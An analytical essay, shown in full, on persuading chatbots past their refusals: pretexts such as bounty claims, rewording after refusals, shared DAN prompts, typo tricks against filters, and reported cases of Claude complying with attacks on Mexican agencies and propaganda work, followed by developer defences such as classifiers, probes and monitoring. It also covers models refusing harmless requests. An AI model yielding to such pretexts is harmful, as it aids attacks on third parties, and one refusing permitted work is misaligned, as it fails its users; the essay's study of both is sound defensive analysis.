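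Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* reports that Claude refused at first but later complied. This makes the breach better evidence that users can talk a model out of its rules than the extortion case, in which Anthropic mentions no refusal. But Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* adds that on 27 December 2025 the attacker followed the bounty claim with a 1,084-line hacking manual. Claude may therefore have complied because of the claim, the manual or simply being asked again.

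Once Claude was complying with the attacker's requests, it carried out much of the attack. Gambit counted 1,088 prompts in 34 sessions, which led to 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt. Claude Code ran about three quarters of the commands sent to government computers. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The campaign reached nine agencies before it ended in mid-February 2026.

Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* lists 195 million identities with tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records among the stolen data. Mexico has about 130 million people, so 195 million can't be a count of living residents. It may include companies, dead people or duplicates.

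The breach is less well confirmed than the number of articles about it suggests. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* takes its figures from Hackread, which takes them from Gambit, and Live Science also relies on Gambit. Live Science attributes the breach to a small group, while the other two attribute it to a single hacker. Gambit released its research alongside news that it had raised $61 million, so it stood to benefit from a striking story. Still, it worked from the attacker's own conversations and had no product of its own to defend.

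Bug bounty work is a difficult pretext to guard against because the claim can be true. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an attacker with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters who claimed to have collected genuine bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Even if a model could check whether a user was a registered bounty hunter, the check would have revealed little about this attacker's intentions.

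### Where the two meanings meet

In these crimes, the criminals first used conversational vibe hacking on the model, then had it carry out cybercrime as an agent. Chris Bakke also talked the Watsonville chatbot out of its intended behaviour, but it could only produce text.

A rough formula separates the two contributions:

Expected break-ins = targets × P(model complies) × P(attack works | model complies)

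A pretext can make an agent more likely to cooperate, but whether the attack then succeeds depends largely on the agent's abilities. The persuasion experiments measured only cooperation. In the espionage case, the success rate seems to have been fairly low even though the agent cooperated. If a "handful" means four or five, about 15% of the attacks on some 30 organisations succeeded. A more capable agent would succeed more often with the same pretext.

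Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) offer some evidence about the agent's role in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100, yet it had used only 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue, fewer than several accounts rated as low risk. The group differed in how it had the agent link those techniques into a whole operation.

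This supports the view that skill in organising an agent mattered more than the range of things the group asked for. We can't tell from it how much the pretext mattered, because the catalogue classifies attacks, not conversations. Guru and colleagues also work for the company whose model they assessed, and they designed the score themselves.

Anthropic's use of the term has since moved further from persuasion. Its September 2026 report compares some data thefts to "vibe hacking" because the operators set a general goal and left the agent to work out how to reach it, often without understanding the victim's systems. This category is useful for a security team, but it doesn't require persuasion, so an attacker whose agent never refused anything would still be vibe hacking.

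### Refusals and softer wording

The September report also covers propaganda, where some users got round refusals by rewording their requests. One operator was building a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and refused some of the work. According to Anthropic, the operator then "negotiated sanitized wording" and kept working towards the same capability.

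Another user, whom Anthropic links to Russian state influence work, supplied content to a radio station in the Central African Republic. He had Claude design a system that scored the staff's articles partly on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, he relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. He also asked Claude to name real people as militants, aiming to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, so he turned to claims from anonymous sources instead.

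These users kept their purpose but changed how they described it, without offering compliments or credentials. This might work because a model's trained refusals depend partly on what a request looks like. Not every such case was a complete success. Claude's refusal in one case meant that the accusation didn't name the militants, which probably made it less dangerous. Researchers who score answers only as refusals or compliance would miss that difference.

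Anthropic also reports some refusals that held. In an operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria, Claude declined several requests about covert interrogation and creating fake personas on a large scale. But it helped the same user profile possible recruits and write to them in the regional dialect of Arabic. Translation and editing look harmless in most conversations, so the user may not have needed to persuade Claude to do much of this work.

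### Why the cases give no success rate

Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it found, and writes that they "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues selected their 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because these had enough detail to classify. Neither collection is likely to include someone who claims to be a security tester, gets a refusal and gives up, or someone who succeeds and is never caught. The missing failures make pretexts look more effective than they are and the missing successes do the opposite, but nobody outside the companies can tell which group is larger.

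That all three crimes involved a claim of permission is weak evidence that the claim works well. It may only be popular. To take invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 attackers claim to be authorised testers and 1% of them succeed, while 1,000 attackers make no such claim and 5% of them succeed. The share of successful attackers who used the pretext is then:

(10,000 × 0.01) / (10,000 × 0.01 + 1,000 × 0.05) = 100 / 150 = 67%

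Two thirds of the successful attackers would have used the pretext, even though it had the lower success rate. Reported cases can at best show that 67% share. They can't be used to estimate the success rates of 1% and 5%.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Guru and colleagues rated about 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year they studied and about 56% in the second. They think attackers were asking for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

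A developer could get better evidence by randomly sampling all conversations in which users claim to be authorised testers, including those that didn't lead to a ban. Reviewers could then compare how often the model complied with these requests and with similar ones made without the claim. They would still have to find out which users were telling the truth.

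## How users learn and share these strategies

When Claude refused to help break into Mexican government systems, the attacker kept going, and Claude later complied. People who steer chatbots on purpose often persist in this way. They send a request, read the refusal, guess which part of the request caused it, and reword. The refusal can help them guess, because chatbots tend to explain why they are declining. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with people who had started doing this around the time of ChatGPT's release. One described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two.

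### How repetition changes the odds

Persistence can make up for a low success rate. Suppose a request succeeds on 6% of tries and each try is independent of the others. The chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.94 multiplied by itself 20 times, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.94²⁰ = 0.71

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 12 | 52% |
| 20 | 71% |
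| 50 | 95% |

Treating replies as independent is reasonable when a user sends the same prompt in fresh conversations or regenerates the answer. One interviewee told Inie and colleagues about people who regenerate a reply 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and call the model 12% toxic. That figure is a fair estimate for that prompt, but not for others.

The calculation can greatly overstate the user's chance of success if the 6% is an average over different requests. Suppose the model complies 60% of the time with one request in ten and never with the other nine. The average is still 6% per try, but a user who picks one of the ten at random and tries it 20 times has only about a 10% chance of success. GPT-4o was this uneven in the Wharton team's 2025 tests.

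It can also underestimate the chance of success, because users learn. If rewording doubles the success rate from 6% to 12% for the last ten of 20 tries, the chance of at least one success rises from 71% to 85%. If the user continues in the same conversation, the earlier refusals stay in the context window, which can raise or lower the chance of success depending on the model, as Jordan found.

Monitoring changes the sum more than any of this. Suppose that after each failed try there is a 10% chance that the company bans the account. The user then reaches the next try only by failing and escaping the ban, which has a chance of 0.94 × 0.9, or 0.846. The chance of succeeding within 20 tries becomes:

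0.06 × (1 + 0.846 + 0.846² + … + 0.846¹⁹) = 0.38

Unlimited tries would raise this only to 39%, because the ban nearly always comes first. A second account would raise it to 61%, so much depends on how easily a banned user can get another one. A ban after a success comes too late to prevent it, but can stop the user from building on it.

### Curiosity, play and work

Inie and colleagues conducted 28 interviews in December 2022 and January 2023. They approached the people most active in public discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The group included university researchers, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers asked interviewees to demonstrate an attack on screen if they were willing. They then labelled more than 2,000 passages of the transcripts and built their account from the patterns they found.

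Most interviewees attacked models in their own time because they were curious or enjoyed it. One asked, "Does it need a purpose?" Many were also worried about where the technology was heading. One wanted to show the public that the safeguards would fail immediately against a clever opponent, so that people would not trust OpenAI's assurances. Others tested models for a living or hoped to be hired to do so. Attention was also a motive, and one interviewee's post, in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, reached about 100,000 people.

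The researchers sorted what these people did into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Some were technical, such as encoding the request, but many were social, such as claims of authority, fictional scenarios and gradual escalation. One interviewee would first ask how to get more paper clips, then how to get a thousand tons, then a million. He hoped the model would eventually explain how to turn all the matter on Earth into paper clips, which it usually did only after he pressed it.

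Few users kept orderly records. A typical attempt took between 15 minutes and an afternoon, and people kept what they learned in scattered notes, screenshots and group chats. Even professional testers, who started from an academic framework, went back to collecting tricks as Twitter users did. Ideas spread quickly this way, but it is hard to find out which ones work because people post their successes and seldom count their failures.

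Inie and colleagues define the activity as non-malicious and recruited people who discussed it openly, so their interviews can't establish that most jailbreakers mean no harm. They acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. The interviews are better evidence of the range of motives than of how common each one is.

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied a broader group of 92 people with varied expertise. According to Inie and colleagues' summary, participants with no specialised training could jailbreak models effectively, but those who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. Ordinary language seems to be enough to get started, and practice probably helps, although the models tested are now old.

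### Prompts passed between strangers

Users can copy a prompt that has worked for somebody else instead of finding one by trial and error. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks.

The title refers to the best-known family of these prompts, which cast ChatGPT as a character called DAN who could "do anything now". Some versions gave the character points and threatened to take them away if it refused. Most of the prompts were long, averaging 555 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). Users paste them in all at once, which is less conversational than the flattery or gradual requests discussed earlier, but many of the prompts rely on the same role-play and claims of special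 permission.

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept posting for more than 100 days. The most prolific account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over about eight months, adapting them as new models came out. Prompts generally appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because members worried that developers would notice it and had asked each other not to post it publicly. From September 2023, the websites became the main source, supplying more than 75% of the jailbreaks.

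Shen and colleagues then tested 55 of the most widely shared prompts on questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted. They ran every question five times with each prompt:

13 areas × 30 questions × 55 prompts × 5 runs = 107,250 samples

GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak and 68.5% with one, on average. The best prompt reached 99.8%. The 41.0% is high because the questions covered areas such as political lobbying and legal opinions, which the model rarely refused to discuss. Jailbreaks raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7% on questions about illegal activity but lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6% on lobbying. In one case, the prompt had the model play a character devoted to men's desires, and in that role it declined to write campaign emails.

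Users made their prompts longer as OpenAI updated the model, but longer prompts were not reliably more successful. With only 55 prompts, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. Still, users seem to have added text without good evidence that it helped, which is easy to do without testing shorter versions.

### Beginners on cybercrime forums

If copied prompts made crime easy, it should show on the forums where beginners ask how to become hackers. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked there in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, the largest study of its kind so far. They searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms such as "ChatGPT", "prompt" and "vibe coding", and found 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

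The researchers used software to group the threads by topic and track each topic over time. Two of them then read 3,203 threads closely. They chose 300 at random and another 300 at random from across the topics. A language model had picked out the other 2,603 as related to vibe coding or vibe hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

About a fifth of the threads that the language model picked were irrelevant, and nearly all the rest were about AI-assisted coding, which gave a misleading picture. The random samples showed that members more often used AI for other things, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money.

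Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI had made cybercrime easier for people with few skills. Forum members were excited by "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as unrestricted, but they mostly asked for free access or speculated about what the chatbots might do. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used them to learn hacking or build working tools. The people behind one much-publicised service eventually wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

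Coding assistants mainly helped people who could already program. These people used them for routine work, often in ordinary jobs or hobby projects, where they might previously have searched the web for an error message. One forum member warned that without a basic understanding of code, you would not know which part had broken and would struggle to ask the chatbot to fix it. Beginners also had an easier alternative, since the forums were already full of ready-made attack scripts.

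This fits the earlier distinction between getting a model to comply and carrying out an attack that works. Carrying out the attack may be the main obstacle for a beginner who can't recognise a faulty program.

Newcomers also wanted company, reputation and the sense of being a hacker, as well as technical instruction. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this social learning matters as much to them as the knowledge. A jailbroken model might explain an attack, but it can't give a newcomer a reputation among other hackers. Members complained when others posted text written by chatbots, and one wrote, "I come here for human interaction." Even the long threads about Dark AI seem to have been more a shared pastime than practical instruction.

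AI companies and security firms have claimed that AI lowers the barrier to cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues are wary of these claims because the firms rarely release their data, and security vendors have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat. But the company reports and the forum study cover different people. Anthropic reports on crimes serious enough for it to notice, such as the Claude Code extortion case, while the forum study describes what ordinary members of open forums say to one another. A few capable criminals could gain a great deal from AI even if most beginners gain almost nothing.

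The forum study could also have missed successful users, because it excluded invitation-only groups and because people who make money from a method may keep it to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods normally give rise to guides and tools for sale, and they found hardly any. That argument is reasonable, but it is weaker if the trade has moved to Telegram or Discord, as they concede it may have. The threads also stop at 10 December 2025, seventeen days before the attacker in the Mexican case sent Claude a hacking manual.

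The researchers are openly sceptical of the AI industry, and their finding of little disruption suits that view. They note that their finding about safeguards does not fit their scepticism. They conclude that safeguards work by making misuse slower and more expensive, although determined users can still get round them.

### Fixes and rewordings

Jailbreaking mainstream chatbots became noticeably harder for members of these forums after late 2024. They complained that methods were difficult to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some turned to open models they could run on their own computers. A jailbreak for a downloaded model keeps working because no company can update that copy, but Hughes and colleagues report that these models were generally slower, less useful and demanding to run. Others looked for new accounts. Members actively traded chatbot accounts on the forums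 and asked for help evading bans.

Shen and colleagues ran the same shared jailbreak prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. On average, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Questions asked without a jailbreak succeeded 41% to 42% of the time on all three. By November, a user who pasted in a typical jailbreak was much less likely to get an answer than one who simply asked.

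The November model refused even to add one and one when the question came with one of these prompts. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text regardless of the question. The safeguard was easy to evade with typing errors. Introducing them into 5% of the words raised the average success rate to 38.8%, still slightly below the rate for questions asked without a jailbreak prompt, and it usually took fewer than ten altered versions to find one that beat the original. The gain was clearer for the strongest prompt, whose success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7% when 10% of its words contained errors.

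Sharing jailbreaks speeds up the work of both users and developers. Inie and colleagues note that developers also used the public collections to see what needed fixing. Somebody who posts a prompt gains credit and helps other users, but the prompt will probably stop working sooner. People who want to keep using a method therefore have a reason to hide it, as the Discord members did, so the prompts that researchers can collect may not be the ones that work longest.

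Inie and colleagues also observed that particular techniques go out of date sooner than the strategies behind them. The original DAN prompts stopped spreading after October 2023, but users still get models to play characters and claim authority. In late 2025, one forum member advised others to start with an innocent part of the subject and work towards the forbidden part, rather than ask a model outright to drop its restrictions. "It's just social engineering except its AI," he wrote. A developer can block a known prompt fairly easily, but a strategy is harder to block because the next user will word it differently and many harmless conversations develop in the same way.

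### How common deliberate steering is

Forum posts and published cases come from people with a special interest in jailbreaking, so they provide little evidence about ordinary use. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked more widely in *Values in the Wild*. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on judgement than on fact. Claude models then recorded which values each side expressed and how Claude responded to the user's values, partly so that no person had to read the conversations.

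Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0% of these conversations (about 9,200), either by refusing a request or by actively promoting opposing values. This typically happened when the request was likely to break Anthropic's usage policy.

The 3.0% doesn't measure how often people practise vibe hacking, and the true share could be higher or lower. The figure includes users who asked bluntly for something forbidden, were refused and left, but omits users whose steering worked so well that Claude didn't resist. Discarding the more factual conversations may also have removed some requests for forbidden technical instructions.

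Some successful steering left traces. Huang and colleagues found rare, undesirable values in Claude's answers and reported them to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks. This helps find cases to investigate, but it would miss a user who got forbidden help from a model that stayed as polite and professional as usual.

The other collections don't show how often users attempt jailbreaks either. About 9% of the prompts Shen and colleagues gathered were jailbreaks, but the researchers had deliberately included forums devoted to jailbreaking. The Watsonville dealership's chatbot received thousands of attempts after screenshots of it spread online, so that number reflects publicity more than normal behaviour.

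A developer could better estimate how common deliberate steering is by tracking what users do after a refusal. Some leave, some explain an honest purpose, and some change their story while asking for the same thing. Changing the story is the best sign of deliberate steering, although an innocent user who meets an over-cautious refusal might do the same. Even a very low rate could matter. On a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day, one in 100,000 would be 1,000 a day.

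### Resistance, scrutiny or misuse

People who study jailbreaking disagree about what kind of act it is. *Power at the Prompt* (2025), a master's dissertation from the University of Warwick, presents it as resistance. The student read about 500 prompts and policy documents, some from Shen and colleagues' public collection. The analysis uses the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of "counter-conduct", which is resistance that arises within a system of control and uses that system's own rules. For example, developers train a model to obey instructions about its role, and users of the DAN prompt relied on that obedience when they told the model to ignore the developer.

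On this view, a few companies decide what millions of people may ask and in what tone, and jailbreakers contest that power. The dissertation describes users treating the wording of company policies as "ammunition" for new jailbreaks, so each new rule also gives them material for getting around it. It concludes that AI systems may never be fully secure, and that companies should be more open and write their rules with users.

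The argument is somewhat persuasive when a rule mainly protects a company's image, or when the model refuses something harmless. But the student chose the texts for close reading, and a prompt's wording is poor evidence of its writer's motives. The dissertation's idea of resistance also includes a string of nonsense characters that a computer found by optimisation, so it's hard to think of a jailbreak it would exclude.

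A more modest defence is that jailbreaking is a form of scrutiny. Companies have an interest in describing their models as safe, and outsiders can check only by trying to make the models fail. Private reports don't always get a response. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to five organisations, including OpenAI, and only one had acknowledged them by the time the paper was submitted. This gives testers a reason to publish, but publishing also gives everyone else the method. Someone had complained to one of Inie and colleagues' interviewees that his writing about jailbreaks was turning them into a craze.

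Those who call jailbreaking misuse can point to victims outside the conversation. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, one seller used AI to make fake nude pictures of any woman a customer chose, for a dollar a picture. The rule against making such pictures protects these women, even if it also helps a company's reputation, and breaking it is not a protest on their behalf.

Another interviewee judged these strategies by their effects on others. He saw no great problem with getting a chatbot to say something rude if only the person who provoked it sees the answer, but he objected to tricking a public bot into abusing strangers. This distinction works well for offensive jokes but less well for instructions such as a recipe for a weapon, which somebody could later use to harm others even if only one person saw the answer.

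## What developers do to resist it, and what that costs

Developers rely mainly on a model's training to handle ordinary misbehaviour, such as a rude joke, and add costlier safeguards where a single answer, such as a weapon recipe, could do great harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these in Mythos, which it offers only to vetted people and organisations.

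### Training the model to hold its position

Training could in principle teach a model to recognise flattery or a false credential as a tactic, even when the user types no forbidden word. OpenAI uses automated attackers to produce manipulative conversations, then trains its models to resist them. It also trains them to reason before answering, so they can compare a request with OpenAI's rules. Reasoning is only a partial defence, since persuasion still worked on the reasoning models in the 2026 Wharton experiment.

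OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For a similar set of tests, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly. If OpenAI built the cybersecurity set in the same way, the gap between the two models overstates the improvement.

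Half the prompts in those similar tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so they are a better check on whether resistance extends to new approaches. OpenAI also ran attackers that adjusted their strategy after each reply. The model passed only if it resisted every attempt, so this test accounts for persistence. Astra did better than earlier models. In automated tests where a user tried to override instructions from OpenAI or the deploying company, roughly as Chris Bakke did at Watsonville, it resisted 99.99% of attempts. With a score that high, developers can learn little more from the test, and a more inventive human might still succeed.

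Anthropic's results are more mixed. Its policy experts wrote descriptions of manipulative users, and Claude Opus 4.6 played those users over many turns. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to academic or historical justifications. In a separate audit, it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

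For single messages, Anthropic tested harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with no classifiers running. It tested each model through the programming interface without a system prompt, and again with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own site, Claude.ai:

| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests, no system prompt | The same, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | The same, Claude.ai |
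|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failures from 5.33% to 0.47%, but the model then refused a few harmless requests. Some of the original failures were debatable. In one, the model declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make injecting safer. Many doctors would call that good advice, but Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted such detail as a failure.

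### Classifiers that read the exchange

Complimenting a model may lead it to write out a dangerous procedure, but the procedure reads much the same however the user obtained it. A classifier that checks the model's replies can therefore detect the procedure without identifying the social strategy behind it. A classifier that checks only the user's messages has less evidence.

Anthropic's best-documented filters are its constitutional classifiers, which it trains on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. That version also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

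That version used one classifier for the user's messages and another that read the reply in isolation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the request while the model is still writing. This made the filter harder to evade but half as expensive again, so they added a much cheaper first stage called a linear probe:

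p(harmful) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations the model has already computed, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. A separate classifier reads the exchange only when the probe's score passes a threshold, and the system then combines the two scores.

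The researchers compared four designs. Red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of them at least half as fully as an unguarded model would:

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
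|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computation. If the older design still added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, the newest would add less than 1%.

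The improvement in the refusal rate is smaller than the paper by Cunningham and colleagues suggests. They compare their rate of 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but when they rebuilt the older design, its rate was only 0.073%. Most of the fall must therefore have come from something other than the new architecture, perhaps the choice of threshold.

The evidence that the final design resists jailbreaks better than the first is also weak by itself. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate, which is stronger evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme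 found universal jailbreaks for the third design, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

All the researchers work at Anthropic, but the company has published some results from outside testers for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, which also use a probe followed by a classifier. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful information for two of 200 queries.

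Cybersecurity requests are harder to classify than weapons requests because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Fable 5.1 blocks significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1 still blocks some harmless work. On most interfaces, the system passes a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it.

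These classifiers work best where the harm is visible in the text. They would not have helped the Watsonville dealership, because an offer to sell a car contains nothing dangerous. They would also be less effective against much of the propaganda work in Anthropic's September report, where a translation or a neutrally worded scoring system looked like ordinary office work.

### How small error rates add up

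Even an accurate filter is wrong most of the time when it searches for something rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million conversations are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 malicious conversations | 950 | 50 |
| 9,999,000 harmless conversations | 49,995 | 9,949,005 |

The share of flags that are correct is:

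950 / (950 + 49,995) = 1.9%

If a person spent five minutes on each flagged conversation, the review would take about 4,200 hours. A company that banned every flagged user automatically would ban more than fifty harmless users for each malicious one.

A second filter can remove most of the false flags. If it keeps 90% of the malicious conversations it receives and only 2% of the harmless ones, 855 malicious and about 1,000 harmless conversations remain, and 46% of flags are correct. However, the two filters together miss 145 malicious conversations instead of 50. The calculation assumes that the second filter doesn't simply repeat the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, which is one reason combining a probe with a classifier works well.

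Their 0.05% flag rate would mean 5,000 flags in 10 million conversations. If 1,000 of those conversations were malicious, at least four fifths of the flags would be wrong, even if the filter caught every malicious one. The harm from a wrong flag depends on how the developer responds. Refusing a question about chemistry is a nuisance, but a ban or a police report could seriously harm an innocent person.

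### Monitoring, stored conversations and bans

Developers can detect some strategies only by looking at several messages together. A user who changes his story after every refusal, for example, may never send a message that looks suspicious by itself. OpenAI uses a system called safety context to combine warning signs from several conversations. It tested the system on simulated users who might harm themselves or others, and typically no single message revealed the danger.

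For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests and gives its monitors more context. This addresses the main weakness of judging each request separately. But a mistaken judgement can then affect a user across conversations, so a security researcher whom the system wrongly flags may find the model less useful for weeks without knowing why.

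OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools. The monitor checks for unauthorised behaviour by the model, not for manipulative users, though it might stop an agent whose user has talked it into exceeding its authority. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. The monitor can also interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface stops.

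Monitoring reduces users' privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyse what users write and how they behave. When these systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff assess it in context. OpenAI limits the reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality, which lowers the risk of a leak, but a stranger still reads the conversation. The base-rate example suggests that most of the people affected may have done nothing wrong. Some of them will have been writing about illness, violence or suicide, because those subjects are more likely to trigger a filter.

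To connect one conversation with the next, a company has to keep some record of them. Keeping the full text lets a reviewer check whether a suspicion was fair, but exposes more if somebody steals or demands the records. A risk score alone reveals less, but leaves an innocent user with little evidence with which to contest a suspicion. A probe that runs while the model writes can block an answer without anyone storing or reading the exchange, but it can't recognise a pattern that spans several weeks.

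Some forms of review are less intrusive. Anthropic measured how often Fable 5.1's filters blocked work on finding software flaws by having a language model grade samples of real traffic, using an aggregation method that it says preserves privacy. This works for measuring a filter, but deciding to ban someone eventually requires looking at that person's account.

OpenAI says that when it bans a user, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. But to recognise a banned user behind a new account, the company has to collect and compare identifying information about everyone who signs up.

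The last step is to warn other companies. After the 2025 extortion case, Anthropic shared technical indicators, which are typically details such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files. These help another company recognise the same criminal's equipment, but not the same cover story, which anyone can reword.

### Warmth and firmness

Most of these defences limit how far a model adapts to its user, but some people need it to adapt. A person in distress, for example, may need patience before advice. The clearest evidence of a conflict comes from the *FIGS* benchmark, where the same instruction that made Gemini 3.8 Flash much less sycophantic also made it much worse at handling users' confidences and choices.

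Anthropic has seen milder versions in its own models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses. Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones.

Other results suggest that warmth and firmness need not conflict. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time with the one on Claude.ai. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 points, but the difference exceeds their sum. Refusals of harmless questions on the subject rose only from zero to 0.45%. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. When Lu and colleagues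 held the Assistant persona in place inside two models, the models' scores for emotional intelligence did not fall. Better training can evidently improve both warmth and firmness, even if tightening a given model's rules usually makes one of them worse.

Meincke and colleagues suggest another reason to keep models somewhat responsive to social cues. If models respond to praise and shared identity, people with honest purposes might get better work from them through encouragement and candid feedback, as a thoughtful manager does with a colleague. They offer this as a question for research, but experiments with tips, threats and politeness have found little overall effect on accuracy.

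A model that responds to users' explanations also lets honest users correct its mistakes. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, notes that the model refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The commentary calls this acceptable, especially if users can talk the model out of a mistaken refusal, as Claude has traditionally let them do. But a dishonest user can offer the same explanation as an honest one. A developer who makes the model ignore such explanations closes this loophole but also stops honest users from correcting mistaken refusals, which then do more harm.

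### Answering alike whatever the tone

One proposal is to train a model to give the same answer however the user frames the request. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models. They paired each plain request with the same request plus a jailbreak or the user's opinion. In the first version, they recorded the model's answer to the plain prompt and trained the model to give that answer to both. In the second, they trained the model's activations on the longer prompt to match those on the plain one.

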